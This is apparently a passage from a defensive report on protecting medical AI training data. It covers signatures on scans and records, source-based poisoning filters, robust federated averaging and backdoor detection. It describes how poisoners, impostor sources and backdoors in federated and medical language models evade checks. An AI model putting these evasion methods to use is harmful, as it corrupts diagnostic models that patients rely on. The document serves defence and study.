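| When someone alters the scan | Scanner's signature | Radiologist's signature | Does the report match the altered image? |
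|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner signs | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| Between the scanner and the radiologist | Fails | Valid | Yes |
| After the radiologist signs | Fails | Fails | No |

Mirsky and colleagues studied attacks that alter a scan before the diagnosis. The radiologist's signature doesn't protect against these attacks, because a radiologist fooled by a fake tumour will sign the altered scan. Only the scanner's signature can reveal the change, and only if the radiologist's viewing software checks it and the attacker hasn't reached the scanner itself.

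The creator signature also doesn't have to cover the patient's name or patient number, though a manufacturer may add them. If it covers only the required minimum, someone could swap the names on two scans and both signatures would stay valid. A research team that looked up each patient's diagnosis by name would then give both scans the wrong label. The authorization signature protects better against this swap because it must also cover whatever details the signer can check on the screen.

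People outside the hospital may find the signatures hard to judge. NEMA's basic rules for signatures let each site decide how to issue and verify certificates, and a hospital may issue its own. A developer in another country then has to find out whether the certificate belongs to the hospital. The rules also still permit MD5, an old hash function that its inventors recommend against using. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who prepared such a pair could get the harmless file signed and later substitute the other.

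### Patient records and tissue samples

Training labels often come from patient records. Hospitals can exchange these records in a format called FHIR, which includes a resource named Provenance for documenting where an entry came from. IHE's *Computable Care Guidelines* (2025), a set of rules for using FHIR with care guidelines, defines Provenance as a record of the entities and processes that produced, delivered or otherwise influenced another resource.

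In an example from HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, a fictional doctor signs the fourth version of a document, and the entry gives the time and the purpose, which is treatment. The version number could help a developer tell which version of a report a training label came from, for example if a radiologist writes "no cancer" on Monday and corrects the report on Tuesday.

Software can create Provenance entries too. *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction*, or mXDE, covers programs that pull individual facts from longer documents, such as a blood pressure reading from a discharge letter. The entry identifies the program and the letter, so a person can check whether the program extracted the number correctly.

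The signature in a Provenance entry is optional and doesn't have to be cryptographic. HL7 also accepts a picture of a handwritten signature, which anyone could copy from another document. A developer counting "signed" records would therefore have to count cryptographic signatures and pictures separately.

A newer standard, ISO 23494 (*Biotechnology — Provenance information model for biological material and data*), covers tissue samples and genetic data. Part 1 came out in June 2026, replacing a 2023 specification, and covers the history of a sample and its data from collection to analysis. Laboratory machines can't supply all of that history, since a gene sequencer has no information about the experiment or how someone prepared the sample. Part 1 therefore divides the work between provenance controllers, processors and providers. Processors, for example, have to generate, store and version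 the records. ISO published Part 2, a common data model, in the same month, when Part 3, on the samples themselves, was still a final draft.

Part 1 doesn't specify who signs. It leaves security to other documents, along with non-repudiation, which prevents signers from later denying what they signed. Both published parts also exclude material and data used for diagnosis or treatment. A biobank that collects tumour samples for research can follow the standard from the start, but a hospital that reuses old biopsies might have records that begin only when a researcher took the samples out of storage.

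### One scan on its way to a dataset

Suppose a hospital uses all the signatures it can. The scanner signs a chest CT, a radiologist approves and signs it, and the hospital's research office prepares it for a shared repository.

The office first removes the patient's identity. Under the basic method in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), it removes or replaces the names of the patient, hospital and operator, the patient's birth date, the scan date and the scanner's serial number. It also gives the file new identification numbers. The scanner's signature covered the old numbers and the equipment details, so it would now fail even though every pixel is the same.

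The office has to delete the signatures in any case, because each contains a certificate that identifies the signer. It generally has to delete the file's list of earlier changes too, since old names may appear there. The file then records that the patient's identity was removed, and how, but no longer contains any evidence of which hospital or scanner it came from. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public collection of cancer scans, bases its de-identification guidance on the same part of the standard, so this problem affects many more hospitals than the one in this example.

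NEMA does offer some ways to keep the evidence, each with a drawback:

- The office can keep the name of the hospital or the details of the scanner. This makes it easier to work out who the patient is, especially if the hospital is small and the disease is rare.
- It can store the original details in the file in encrypted form. But archives may keep the file for decades, and someone may be able to break the encryption by then.
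- It can verify the old signatures and then sign the new file with its own certificate. NEMA mentions this possibility but doesn't require it, and the developer has to take the office's word for the rest.

Next, the office converts the scan into an ordinary image format and shrinks it to the size the model needs. This removes most of what was left of the DICOM header. It also changes the pixels for the first time, so even a signature that covered only the pixels would now fail. A CT scan has thousands of shades of grey and a typical image file has 256, so nobody can reconstruct the original from the copy to check the signature.

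Finally, an annotator reads the radiologist's report and enters "no cancer" in a table. If someone later changes this to "cancer", the image file and its hash stay the same, so a signature on the scan does not protect the label. The radiologist's report can also be signed, under an older DICOM rule for structured reports or in *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft FHIR format in which a practitioner signs as proof of approval. But that signature covers only the report, which the annotator could still misread.

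### A signature for every step

Since no single signature can survive all this, everyone who changes the scan has to sign their own step, much as a hospital does with VAMP's transformation manifests. If handler *i* received a file with hash *a*ᵢ and passed on one with hash *b*ᵢ, the developer checks that every signature is valid and that

*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₊₁

for each pair of neighbouring handlers. The last hash must also match the file that the developer downloaded. A mismatch means that somebody changed the scan between two steps, or left a step out.

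In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for clinical notes, with an entry for each step from extracting the notes to releasing the dataset. The entry for removing identities, for example, lists the version of the method, how many notes a person checked and the hash of the result. For labelling, the record includes the annotators, their instructions and how they settled disagreements. A hospital can publish all this without releasing the notes.

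This design requires signed checksums only at release, so whoever publishes the dataset vouches for everyone who handled the data before them. The team demonstrated the system on 498,000 synthetic notes. Because these notes have no real patients to protect, the demonstration did not test the hardest part, which is proving where records came from while also hiding it.

A full chain shows a developer exactly whom they are trusting:

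| Who signs | What the signature confirms | What the developer still has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The image came from a device with this key | Engineers kept the key safe, and nobody altered the image before signing |
| Radiologist | This is the image that he or she approved | The diagnosis is right |
| Research office | It checked the earlier signatures and removed the identifiers | It really did so, and changed nothing else |
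| Whoever converts the file | This image came from that scan | The program changed only the format and size |
| Annotator | This label belongs to this image | The label is right |

The research office has the most power in this chain, because only the hospital can see the originals. A dishonest employee there could swap two scans and sign the result, and every hash in the chain would still match. If privacy law permits, an auditor with access to the originals could repeat the office's work on a sample of scans and compare the results.

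Even hashes can reveal patients' identities. NEMA warns against unencrypted hashes of patients' names, because an attacker can hash a long list of names and look for a match. Nobody could guess a whole CT scan that way, but an employee with access to the archive could hash the original scans and find out which patient a published hash belongs to. The hospital could avoid this by publishing only the part of the chain that comes after de-identification, but others would then have to trust the hospital more.

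The chain can't prevent an insider from signing a false label, but it narrows down who was responsible. If a developer finds forty flipped labels in a dataset with only one signature, anyone at the hospital could be responsible. If each annotator signed their own labels, the developer can see that all forty came from the same person and recheck that person's other labels.

### How many hospitals do this

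No one seems to have published the share of hospitals that sign their scans or attach cryptographic signatures to FHIR records. The limited evidence on scans is old and discouraging. Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some makers of image archives offered signatures, but that the researchers had never seen the feature in use. With one hospital's permission, they also intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its network and could read it because the hospital hadn't encrypted it. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

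In *How Secure Is Your Radiology Department?*, Stites and Pianykh wrote that security in the DICOM and HL7 standards had "remained nearly untouched" since the 1980s, despite later additions such as Part 15. Practice may have improved since that paper. But Trend Micro, a security company, surveyed DICOM servers exposed to the internet and reported in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that 44% fall into groups that run identical software, so one flaw could affect many hospitals at once.

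Showing that FHIR has a Provenance feature is easier than showing that anyone relies on it. The NHS's *DM-Provenance* uses a Provenance entry to carry the digital signature on a prescription, and the US records company athenahealth includes a standard Provenance profile in its *Implementation Guide*. Neither document gives the number of signed records, and a signed prescription doesn't authenticate the diagnosis that a developer might use as a training label.

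A developer could still ask each hospital what share of its scans had a scanner signature that the research office verified before deleting the signature. This would be a usable version of the "authentication metrics" in the 2024 recommendation, because it measures protection against a specific group of attacks, those that occur between the scanner and the research office. Many hospitals would probably have to report zero. A developer who insisted on a high share would lose all the scans made before a hospital started signing.

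## Scoring a hospital's data by its effect on the model

A hospital can sign every scan it releases and still send wrong labels. A developer who knows which hospital each record came from can look for such errors by training the model with and without each hospital's records and comparing the results. Signatures help here mainly by letting the developer reliably identify each record's source.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues developed this test at IBM Research and described it in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They believed it was the first defence to filter training data by provenance. Until then, people had mostly used provenance records to investigate an attack after a poisoned model had done damage.

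### Training with and without each source

The developer first groups the records by one fact about their origin, such as the device, user account or hospital. This works because poisoned data tends to be concentrated in particular sources. For example, an attacker who breaks into one sensor can alter all of its data but can't alter data from other sensors.

The attacker must not be able to forge the grouping. Cryptographic records can ensure this, but they aren't always needed. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who misreports credit card transactions but can't change which account they belong to. If de-identification removes the hospital's name from a scan, a code such as "source 3" can identify the group instead, provided that nobody can move records from one code to another.

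If the developer has a trusted set, a small body of verified data, the method works as follows:

1. Set the trusted set aside and sort the remaining data by source.
2. Train one model on all the remaining data and another on the same data without one source.
3. Test both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model without the source is more accurate, remove that source for good.
5. Repeat with the next source, using whatever data are left.

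The older RONI method tests single records in a similar way. One record among thousands hardly changes a model, so its effect is harder to distinguish from chance variation than the effect of a whole group. Testing groups also takes less computation. With 5,000 records from five hospitals, the developer retrains the model about five times instead of 5,000. Even five retrainings may be too many for a large model. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, also object that nobody had evaluated the group method on large datasets and that full provenance data may not exist.

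### Doing without a trusted set

Because verified data are expensive, Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version of the method that doesn't need them. The developer randomly splits each source's records into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, they train one model with that source's training half and one without it, then compare the two models on the evaluation records of all the other sources.

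Leaving a source's own records out of the evaluation data stops the source from influencing its own score. In a small simulation with 200 legitimate points in two classes and 30 poisoned points from one source, the true dividing line was at 0, but the poison moved the model's line to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training data brought the line back to −0.20, yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained poisoned points that counted as errors for the better model. Removing those points too raised measured accuracy to 93%.

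This evidence is thin. It comes from a toy simulation whose point counts don't add up to the paper's stated total of 240. The 82% also seems to have been measured on data that still included the poison, whereas the method requires testing both models on the same reduced set. Baracaldo and colleagues left a fuller test of this version for future work.

### The results with sensors and digits

They did test the version with a trusted set, though not on medical data. They used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, and data from simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and honest devices sent none. They compared this version with a calibrated form of RONI.

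In one attack, the attacker took legitimate points from an artificial dataset, flipped their labels and moved them towards the other class. Poisoning 200 of the 1,000 training points cut accuracy by about 20%. The defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to a perfect filter.

In the other attack, the model had to classify handwritten digits as 0 or 4, and the attacker calculated which poisoned points would do the most damage. The defence helped a lot with 90 trusted images and worked nearly as well as a perfect filter with 150. But there were only 120 training images, so a developer with 150 verified images could have trained on those and ignored the devices.

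Baracaldo and colleagues also varied the number of compromised devices and the number of records from each. These are some of the accuracy figures for the first attack, in percent:

| Records per device | Devices compromised | Perfect filter | No defence | Testing whole devices | Testing single records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87 | 68 | 80 | 73 |
| 10 | 30% | 89 | 50 | 66 | 50 |
| 50 | 10% | 93 | 86 | 83 | 89 |
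| 50 | 30% | 93 | 50 | 73 | 51 |
| 70 | 10% | 93 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| 70 | 30% | 93 | 51 | 73 | 52 |

With 30% of the devices compromised, a model without a defence was no more accurate than a coin toss, and testing whole devices clearly helped. But with 10% compromised and 50 records per device, the defence lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%.

The likely reason is that the method threw out honest devices. It excludes a source if the model gets even one more trusted record right without it. An honest source whose data make no real difference can therefore be excluded by chance. The larger the source, the more good data the developer loses, and a hospital is a very large source compared with these devices. A developer could require a minimum drop in accuracy before excluding a hospital, but would then miss milder poisoning.

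The figures are also uneven. With 50 records per device, the defence scored higher when half of the devices were compromised (83%) than when 40% were (74%), although more compromised devices should make its task harder. Chance probably explains some of this, so small differences in the table are not reliable.

The attackers in these experiments wanted to lower overall accuracy, so the results support the 2024 recommendation only for availability attacks. The scoring probably wouldn't detect a backdoor. Verified records don't contain the attacker's trigger, so accuracy on the trusted set would be the same with or without the source that planted the backdoor.

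### Five hospitals and one blood test

An invented example shows how an honest hospital with unusual patients would score. Five hospitals each send 1,000 records of people with chest pain. Each record contains the patient's blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and is labeled "heart attack" or "none". For each troponin level, the model predicts whichever label is more common at that level in its training data.

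Hospitals A, B and C are ordinary general hospitals. D is a heart centre where somebody has changed all 450 heart attacks among patients with high troponin to "none". E treats many people with kidney disease, which can raise troponin without a heart attack. Its labels are correct. The table gives heart attacks first, then "none":

| Hospital | Low troponin | Moderate troponin | High troponin |
|---|---|---|---|
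| A, B and C (each) | 35 / 665 | 120 / 80 | 90 / 10 |
| D, as sent | 15 / 285 | 120 / 80 | 0 / 500 |
| E | 20 / 380 | 50 / 450 | 70 / 30 |
| All five together | 140 / 2,660 | 530 / 770 | 340 / 560 |

Trained on all five, the model predicts "none" for everybody. The developer's trusted set has 1,000 verified records with the same mix of patients as hospital A, so the model gets 665 + 80 + 10 of them right, or 75.5%. Leaving out one hospital at a time gives these results:

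| Training data | Accuracy on the trusted set | Effect of the missing hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 75.5% | |
| Without A (or B, or C) | 75.5% | 0 |
| Without D | 83.5% | −8 points |
| Without E | 79.5% | −4 points |
| Without D and E | 87.5% | |

The method removes the poisoner and then the kidney hospital, and accuracy rises by 12 points. Both removals look right when judged on a trusted set of ordinary patients. The version without a trusted set would also reject both, because most of the evaluation records come from hospitals unlike E.

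Removing hospital E's data makes the model much less accurate for patients like those at E. A model trained on A, B, C and E diagnoses 90% of them correctly. Without E, it diagnoses only 50% correctly, because it predicts a heart attack for all 500 patients with moderate troponin, and 450 of them aren't having one.

Excluding E raises the model's score by 4 points among ordinary patients and lowers it by 40 among kidney patients, so the developer would keep E if kidney patients made up more than 1 in 11 of the trusted records. But ordinary patients would then get the worse model. It would be better to record kidney disease as an input, so that the model can learn a separate rule for kidney patients without becoming worse for the others. The developer would think of this only after asking why E scored badly, which won't happen if a program drops sources without reporting it.

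The order of testing can also matter. If D had flipped its moderate cases too, "none" would remain the more common label there even without E. A developer who tested E before D would see no change and keep E, while one who tested D first would then reject E. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a variant that might avoid this, in which the developer trains on part of the trusted set and adds one source at a time. They had not tried it, and they left cooperation between malicious sources for future work.

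### A floor on error

Without source labels, there is a limit to what any training method can do. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) considered an attacker who corrupts each training example with probability *β* and knows everything about the learning program. They proved that if a developer wants an error rate of at most *ε*, whatever the true pattern in the data, then

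*β* < *ε* / (1 + *ε*)

Solving for the error shows that *ε* must be greater than *β* / (1 − *β*). If the attacker corrupts 10% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error rate of 11% or less, however much data or computing power it uses.

A simplified version of the proof uses one rare type of patient that makes up a share *ε* of all patients. Either all of these patients have the disease or none do, and the developer has to learn which. The attacker replaces the corrupted records with records of this type that carry the wrong label. The training data then contain a share (1 − *β*) × *ε* of correct records about these patients and a share *β* of false ones. When the two shares are equal, the data look the same whichever answer is true, so the developer can only guess. A wrong guess means an error on every patient of this type. Setting *β* = (1 − *β*) × *ε* gives the formula.

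This is a worst case, so corrupting 10% of a real dataset needn't cause an 11% error. The result also assumes that the corruption is malicious. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts malicious corruption with random mistakes, where each label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong. Given enough data, many learning methods can overcome random mistakes and reach any desired accuracy. A clerk who mistypes labels at random is therefore much less of a problem than an annotator who chooses which labels to change.

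### How source labels remove the floor

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that the error floor disappears if the developer knows which source each record came from and the corruption is confined to a fixed fraction of the sources, less than half. The error then approaches that of the best possible model as each source supplies more records, even if the attacker sees all the data and the learning method before rewriting everything in the corrupted sources.

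This method compares the sources with one another and needs no trusted dataset. The distance between two sources is the largest difference in error rate between them for any model of the chosen type. The developer keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the sources kept. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, and then its data can't do much harm.

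For *N* sources of *m* records each, of which *k* are honest and a share *α* is corrupted, the main guarantee is, leaving out the terms for confidence:

excess error ≤ 2 × *s*(*km*) + 6*α* × *s*(*m*)

Excess error is how much a model's error exceeds that of the best possible model. The function *s*(*n*) is an upper bound on how far a model's error on *n* records can differ from its true error. When *s*(*n*) shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it often does, both terms approach zero as *m* grows.

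Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even when some participants are malicious. This holds when the corrupted share is small, but five hospitals may be too few. A hospital that trains only on its own honest data has a guarantee of 2 × *s*(*m*). With one corrupted hospital, the formula gives 2.2 × *s*(*m*) for a group of five, which is slightly worse, and about 0.76 × *s*(*m*) for a group of twenty, which is much better. Real results may be better than the guarantees in all three cases.

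They also proved that more data again fails to remove the error if the developer pools all the records and trains on them as one dataset, even with a robust method. An attacker who controls a fixed share *α* of the sources can then cause an error above *α* / (8(1 − *α*)) with a probability of more than 5%. If the attacker controls one source in five, that error threshold is about 3%, however many records each source has. The guarantee depends on knowing which source each record came from, and the merged Kaggle collections and COVID-19 scans lost that information.

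If the corrupted share stays the same, adding more sources can't make the error approach zero unless each source also contributes more records. A network of many small clinics is therefore harder to protect than a few large hospitals with the same total number of patients.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if all honest sources draw their patients from the same population. In the chest pain example, the best rule for ordinary patients is 87.5% accurate at hospital A, 50% at E and 40.5% on D's falsified records. E, the kidney hospital, therefore differs from A by 37.5 points, and D, the poisoner, by 47. Two similar hospitals with 1,000 records each would typically differ by only a few points, so the filter would reject both E and D.

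It would reject D even if D's labels were correct. D is a heart centre and has far more severe cases than a general hospital, which alone puts it 34 points from A. The with-and-without test would have kept a correctly labelled D, because its labels would agree with the other hospitals' on what each troponin level means. Tests that compare hospitals with one another are therefore more likely to penalise a hospital for an unusual mix of patients than tests of the trained model are.

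A cleverer method can't fully solve this. Konstantinov and colleagues cite work by Qiao on hospitals or other sources that have different patients but share the same correct answers. In that setting, a learner can train a good model for each source but not a single model for all of them that withstands the attacker.

The guarantee also requires that no attacker can pose as multiple sources. Suppose whoever controls D registers five fictitious hospitals in its place and sends similar false records from each. There are now nine sources, and each fictitious hospital passes because it is close to four of the other eight. A, B and C are each close to only two, so the filter rejects the honest hospitals and the model is trained on the false records.

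Authentication prevents this, as long as whoever issues the certificates checks that each applicant is a real and separate hospital. In the theory, its main contribution is to make the number of sources hard to inflate, but it doesn't make the sources independent. If three of five hospitals send their scans to the same annotation company, one dishonest employee there can corrupt a majority of the sources, although every certificate is genuine. The developer should then group the labels by annotator instead of by hospital, which is possible only if someone recorded who assigned each label.

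### When the records stay in the hospital

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model, called updates. The server combines the updates and sends out the new model for the next round. It can't search the records for wrong labels, so it has to control who may send updates, limit the influence of each one, or both.

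A federated learning project can control admission with certificates like those for signed datasets, and accept an update only if an admitted hospital has signed it. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal et al., 2021) describes an early medical system that handled admission without a permanent central authority. It connected the hospitals through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, explains that a program on the ledger admits new members and elects the member that merges the updates. The elected member changes during training.

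According to the review *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications*, the swarm learning team built classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis, leukaemia and lung disease, and simulated the network by dividing datasets among several nodes. This tests whether the training works, but gives little evidence of how well such a network would screen real applicants.

Admission also doesn't control what a member sends. *SwarmMAP*, a more recent project that uses swarm learning to identify cell types, has a component that manages identities and three participants that represent institutions. It combines their models by weighted average, so a compromised participant would affect the result as soon as its model was included.

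*Secure yet fragile* (2026) tested backdoors planted by compromised participants on three collections of small medical images. Under ordinary federated averaging, the trigger worked in up to 99.93% of cases on one collection and 100% on another. Compromised participants would still have valid certificates because they are members of the federation.

### Averaging that ignores outliers

Robust averaging limits the influence of any one update. Suppose the five hospitals send these values for one model parameter: 0.10 from A, 0.12 from B, 0.11 from C, 5.00 from the poisoner D and −0.20 from the kidney hospital E.

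| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five values | 1.03 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the others | 0.11 |
| Krum | Uses the one update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.11 |

D can move the plain average any distance by sending a large enough number. The other rules ignore D, but they also ignore E. The median and the trimmed mean work on each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. Krum also requires the maximum number of attackers in advance, according to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025). A hospital network can only guess that number.

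*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested the median on a model that turns MRI scans of the head into artificial CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four centres with a total of 79 patients trained the model, and a fifth with 23 patients was used only for evaluation. The researchers made each of the four centres the attacker in turn, poisoning its images with random noise mixed in at 10%, 50% or 100%, where 100% replaces the whole image.

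With strong noise, ordinary averaging produced a useless shared model. The median restored it to near its unpoisoned performance in most cases, though some combinations of centres still did significantly worse. With weak noise, the median had no consistent advantage. Raggio and colleagues suggest that weak noise may look like the natural differences between centres, which used different scanners and settings. An attacker could exploit this to degrade the model slowly. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* likewise notes that such differences make malicious participants harder to detect.

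The same study shows a conflict between using the median and protecting privacy. Someone with access to the separate updates could tell very reliably whether a given patient's scans had been in a centre's training data. Secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server can see only their sum, reduced this to roughly chance level. But a server that sees only the sum can't compute the median of the separate updates. Raggio and colleagues tested the median and secure aggregation separately, so their results don't show how a hospital network could have both.

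### Too few hospitals for the rules

Researchers usually test robust averaging with 20 to 100 simulated participants of similar size, whereas medical networks often have three to six hospitals of very different sizes. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a student preprint, examines how eight averaging rules perform in these small, uneven networks. Malkani used three datasets that keep the real division between institutions: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. Malkani trained models more than 54,000 times, with every institution and every possible pair acting as the attacker.

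Some rules don't work with so few hospitals. Krum needs at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker, and Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs seven. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean is the same as the median. If two of the four are malicious, none of the rules offers any protection.

Developers often weight hospitals by size because larger hospitals have more data for the model to learn from, but this can also give one hospital control of the model. In the skin collection, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median therefore always equals that centre's update, so the other five centres have no influence, and the model collapses if that centre is malicious. In federated learning, the server normally has to rely on each hospital's own count of its records. An attacker with a valid certificate and only 100 records could claim to have 10,000 and gain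 the same influence as a hospital that does.

Malkani also measured how much of the harm comes from the attack and how much from losing the attacker's honest data. For each attacked model, there was a matching one trained without the attacker, so that

total drop in accuracy = drop from losing the hospital's data + damage from the attack

The with-and-without test can also separate the harm done by an attack from the harm of losing the attacker's honest data. When the largest hospital attacked under rules that count hospitals equally instead of weighting them, losing its honest data lowered performance by 7.5 to 10.4 points on the skin images and 15.0 to 19.1 points on the heart records. The attack itself lowered performance by only 2.3 to 3.8 points on the skin images and made little difference on the heart records. Under the rules that depend on weights, the attack did most of the harm,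 lowering performance on the skin images by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

Excluding a large hospital therefore stops the damage from its false updates but does not reduce the larger loss. If a bad annotator or a software fault caused the errors, the network gains more by having the hospital correct its labels and rejoin than by excluding it.

Even when nobody attacked, the robust rules gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart collection, this was the Swiss hospital, which was the smallest, with 30 training records. In the other two collections, it tended to be larger institutions, so the rules gave less weight to some of the most plentiful data. A server that receives only updates can't tell whether an outlier is an attacker or an honest hospital with specialized patients, such as a kidney hospital, so someone with access to the records there would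 have to check.

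## What filtering, robust training and recovery add to source checks

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that needs no information about sources, two years before Baracaldo and colleagues filtered training data by source. The developer tracks several measures of the model's accuracy and looks for deviations.

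The researchers first built an attack that generates false records and adds them to the training set. It worked against six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The attacker can cause arbitrary errors, which make the model worse in general, or targeted errors, which make a particular diagnosis more likely. The attack is less effective but still possible when the attacker knows only summary statistics of the training data. Medical papers routinely publish such statistics, so keeping the records secret doesn't stop an outsider from writing plausible false ones.

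### What falling accuracy reveals

The damage from a poisoning attack depends on the model as well as the amount of poisoned data. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) reports an attack that altered patients' recorded status in up to 30% of the training data. At 30%, accuracy fell by 28.21% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, but by only 2.15% for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A developer using the random forest would have been fairly safe without any defence, but might never have noticed the attack, because a 2% drop can look like ordinary variation.

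Some medical models predict a number instead of a diagnosis. In a case study on the blood thinner warfarin, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports that poisoning changed the recommended dose for half the patients by an average of 139%. The paper also proposes TRIM, a robust training method that fits a model, keeps the records it predicts best, refits it on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. An early version of the paper overstated the results because of a programming error, but the corrected TRIM still beat older defences. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested another defence on 26 datasets and found it effective against the attacks they considered.

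TRIM may drop legitimate records from unusual patients along with the poisoned ones. For example, if a patient needs an exceptionally high dose for a genetic reason, their record fits the model badly and may be removed.

The main weakness of accuracy monitoring is that it can miss backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which is not a medical study, compares flipped labels with backdoors and notes that a backdoored model may stay highly accurate on clean data. Medical experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest a similar problem. The language models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks, and Raggio and colleagues found that weak noise in one centre's scans could pass for a normal difference between hospitals.

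### Five threats and five defences

A developer can combine source checks with four other defences. Record-level filtering removes suspicious records before training. Robust training keeps the records but limits how much a few of them can influence the model. Monitoring checks the finished model for problems, and backups preserve older copies of the data and the model.

| Threat | Source checks | Record-level filtering | Robust training | Monitoring | Backups |
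|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File altered in transit | Detect it if the hospital signed the file first | May catch it | Limits the damage from a few files | Reveals large damage | Supply the original |
| Impostor source | Keep it out if someone verifies applicants | May catch odd records | Fails if the impostor poses as many sources | Reveals large damage | Supply the dataset from before the impostor joined |
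| Insider who mislabels cases | Pass the data, but can show who labelled them | Catches labels that clash with similar cases | Copes with a few scattered errors | Works if there are enough verified cases of each disease | Help if the labels were once right |
| Backdoor from a legitimate contributor | Pass the data, but can show who sent them | Catches some | Weakens some | Usually misses it | Supply an older, clean model |
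| Data deleted or locked by ransomware | Show which files are missing | No help | No help | May notice nothing | Restore the data |

When someone alters a signed file in transit, the failed hash check identifies the file with near certainty, and the hospital can send it again. Filtering, robust training and monitoring can detect the change only through its effects, so they can miss a small change.

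Impostors are harder to stop because developers often recognise a source by name alone. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that standard security practice doesn't fully cover insiders, stolen credentials or attackers who borrow a trusted name in a dataset repository.

An insider who changes the labels of forty cancers to "no cancer" passes every source check. A filter called Deep k-NN might catch some of these labels. It compares each image with the most similar images in the training set and flags the image if most of the others have a different label. This should work for a large tumour, as long as most labels of similar scans are correct. A scan with a very small tumour may resemble healthy scans more than other cancer scans, and then the filter would miss the false label. Robust training has trouble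 with rare diseases. If the forty false labels outnumber the correct ones for that disease, a method that discounts the minority will discount the correct labels.

Robust training against backdoors often means differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds random noise. Esfandiari and colleagues note that it currently produces worse models. It also protects best against single records, so a contributor with hundreds of poisoned scans can still have considerable influence.

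Ransomware attacks availability in the older sense, by blocking access to data. If criminals lock the training data, the model already in use keeps giving the same answers, but the developer can't retrain or correct it. Deleting part of the data can do more lasting harm than locking all of it, because the training program may run on what is left without anyone noticing that one hospital's cancer cases are missing. A signed manifest helps reveal such gaps because it lists every file that should be present. The developer also needs at least one backup that the criminals can't reach from the hospital's network, and can use the manifest to check that the restored copy is complete and unchanged.

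### A small set of verified scans

Many filters need a trusted set of examples as a reference for clean data, and some need a large one. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that some published defences assume 100 verified examples, others 1,000, and one a fifth of the training data. Even a little poisoned data in the trusted set can make a filter fail. One filter did worse than random selection when just one of its 100 trusted images was poisoned.

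Inspecting images by eye doesn't reliably catch poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels but subtly altered pixels.

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, needs only about 20 verified examples, but some of them must be known poisons. It works in three steps:

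1. Train a neural network on a separate image collection so that it places similar images close together.
2. Have a forensic expert verify a few examples from the training set. The main tests used two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.
3. Give every other image a poison score based on its similarity to the verified examples, and remove it if the score is at least 0.5.

The score of image *i* is a weighted average over the verified examples *j*:

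score = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*τ* × similarity of *i* and *j*)

Here *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and *τ* controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. With *τ* = 13, close to a value the network learned in one test, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean examples has a score of 0.95, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the clean examples is 0.75 instead, the score is 0.41 and the image stays.

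Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs of things such as cats and lorries. They added 500 clean-label poisons meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. These are the results for one of the stronger attacks:

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack succeeded | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
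| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
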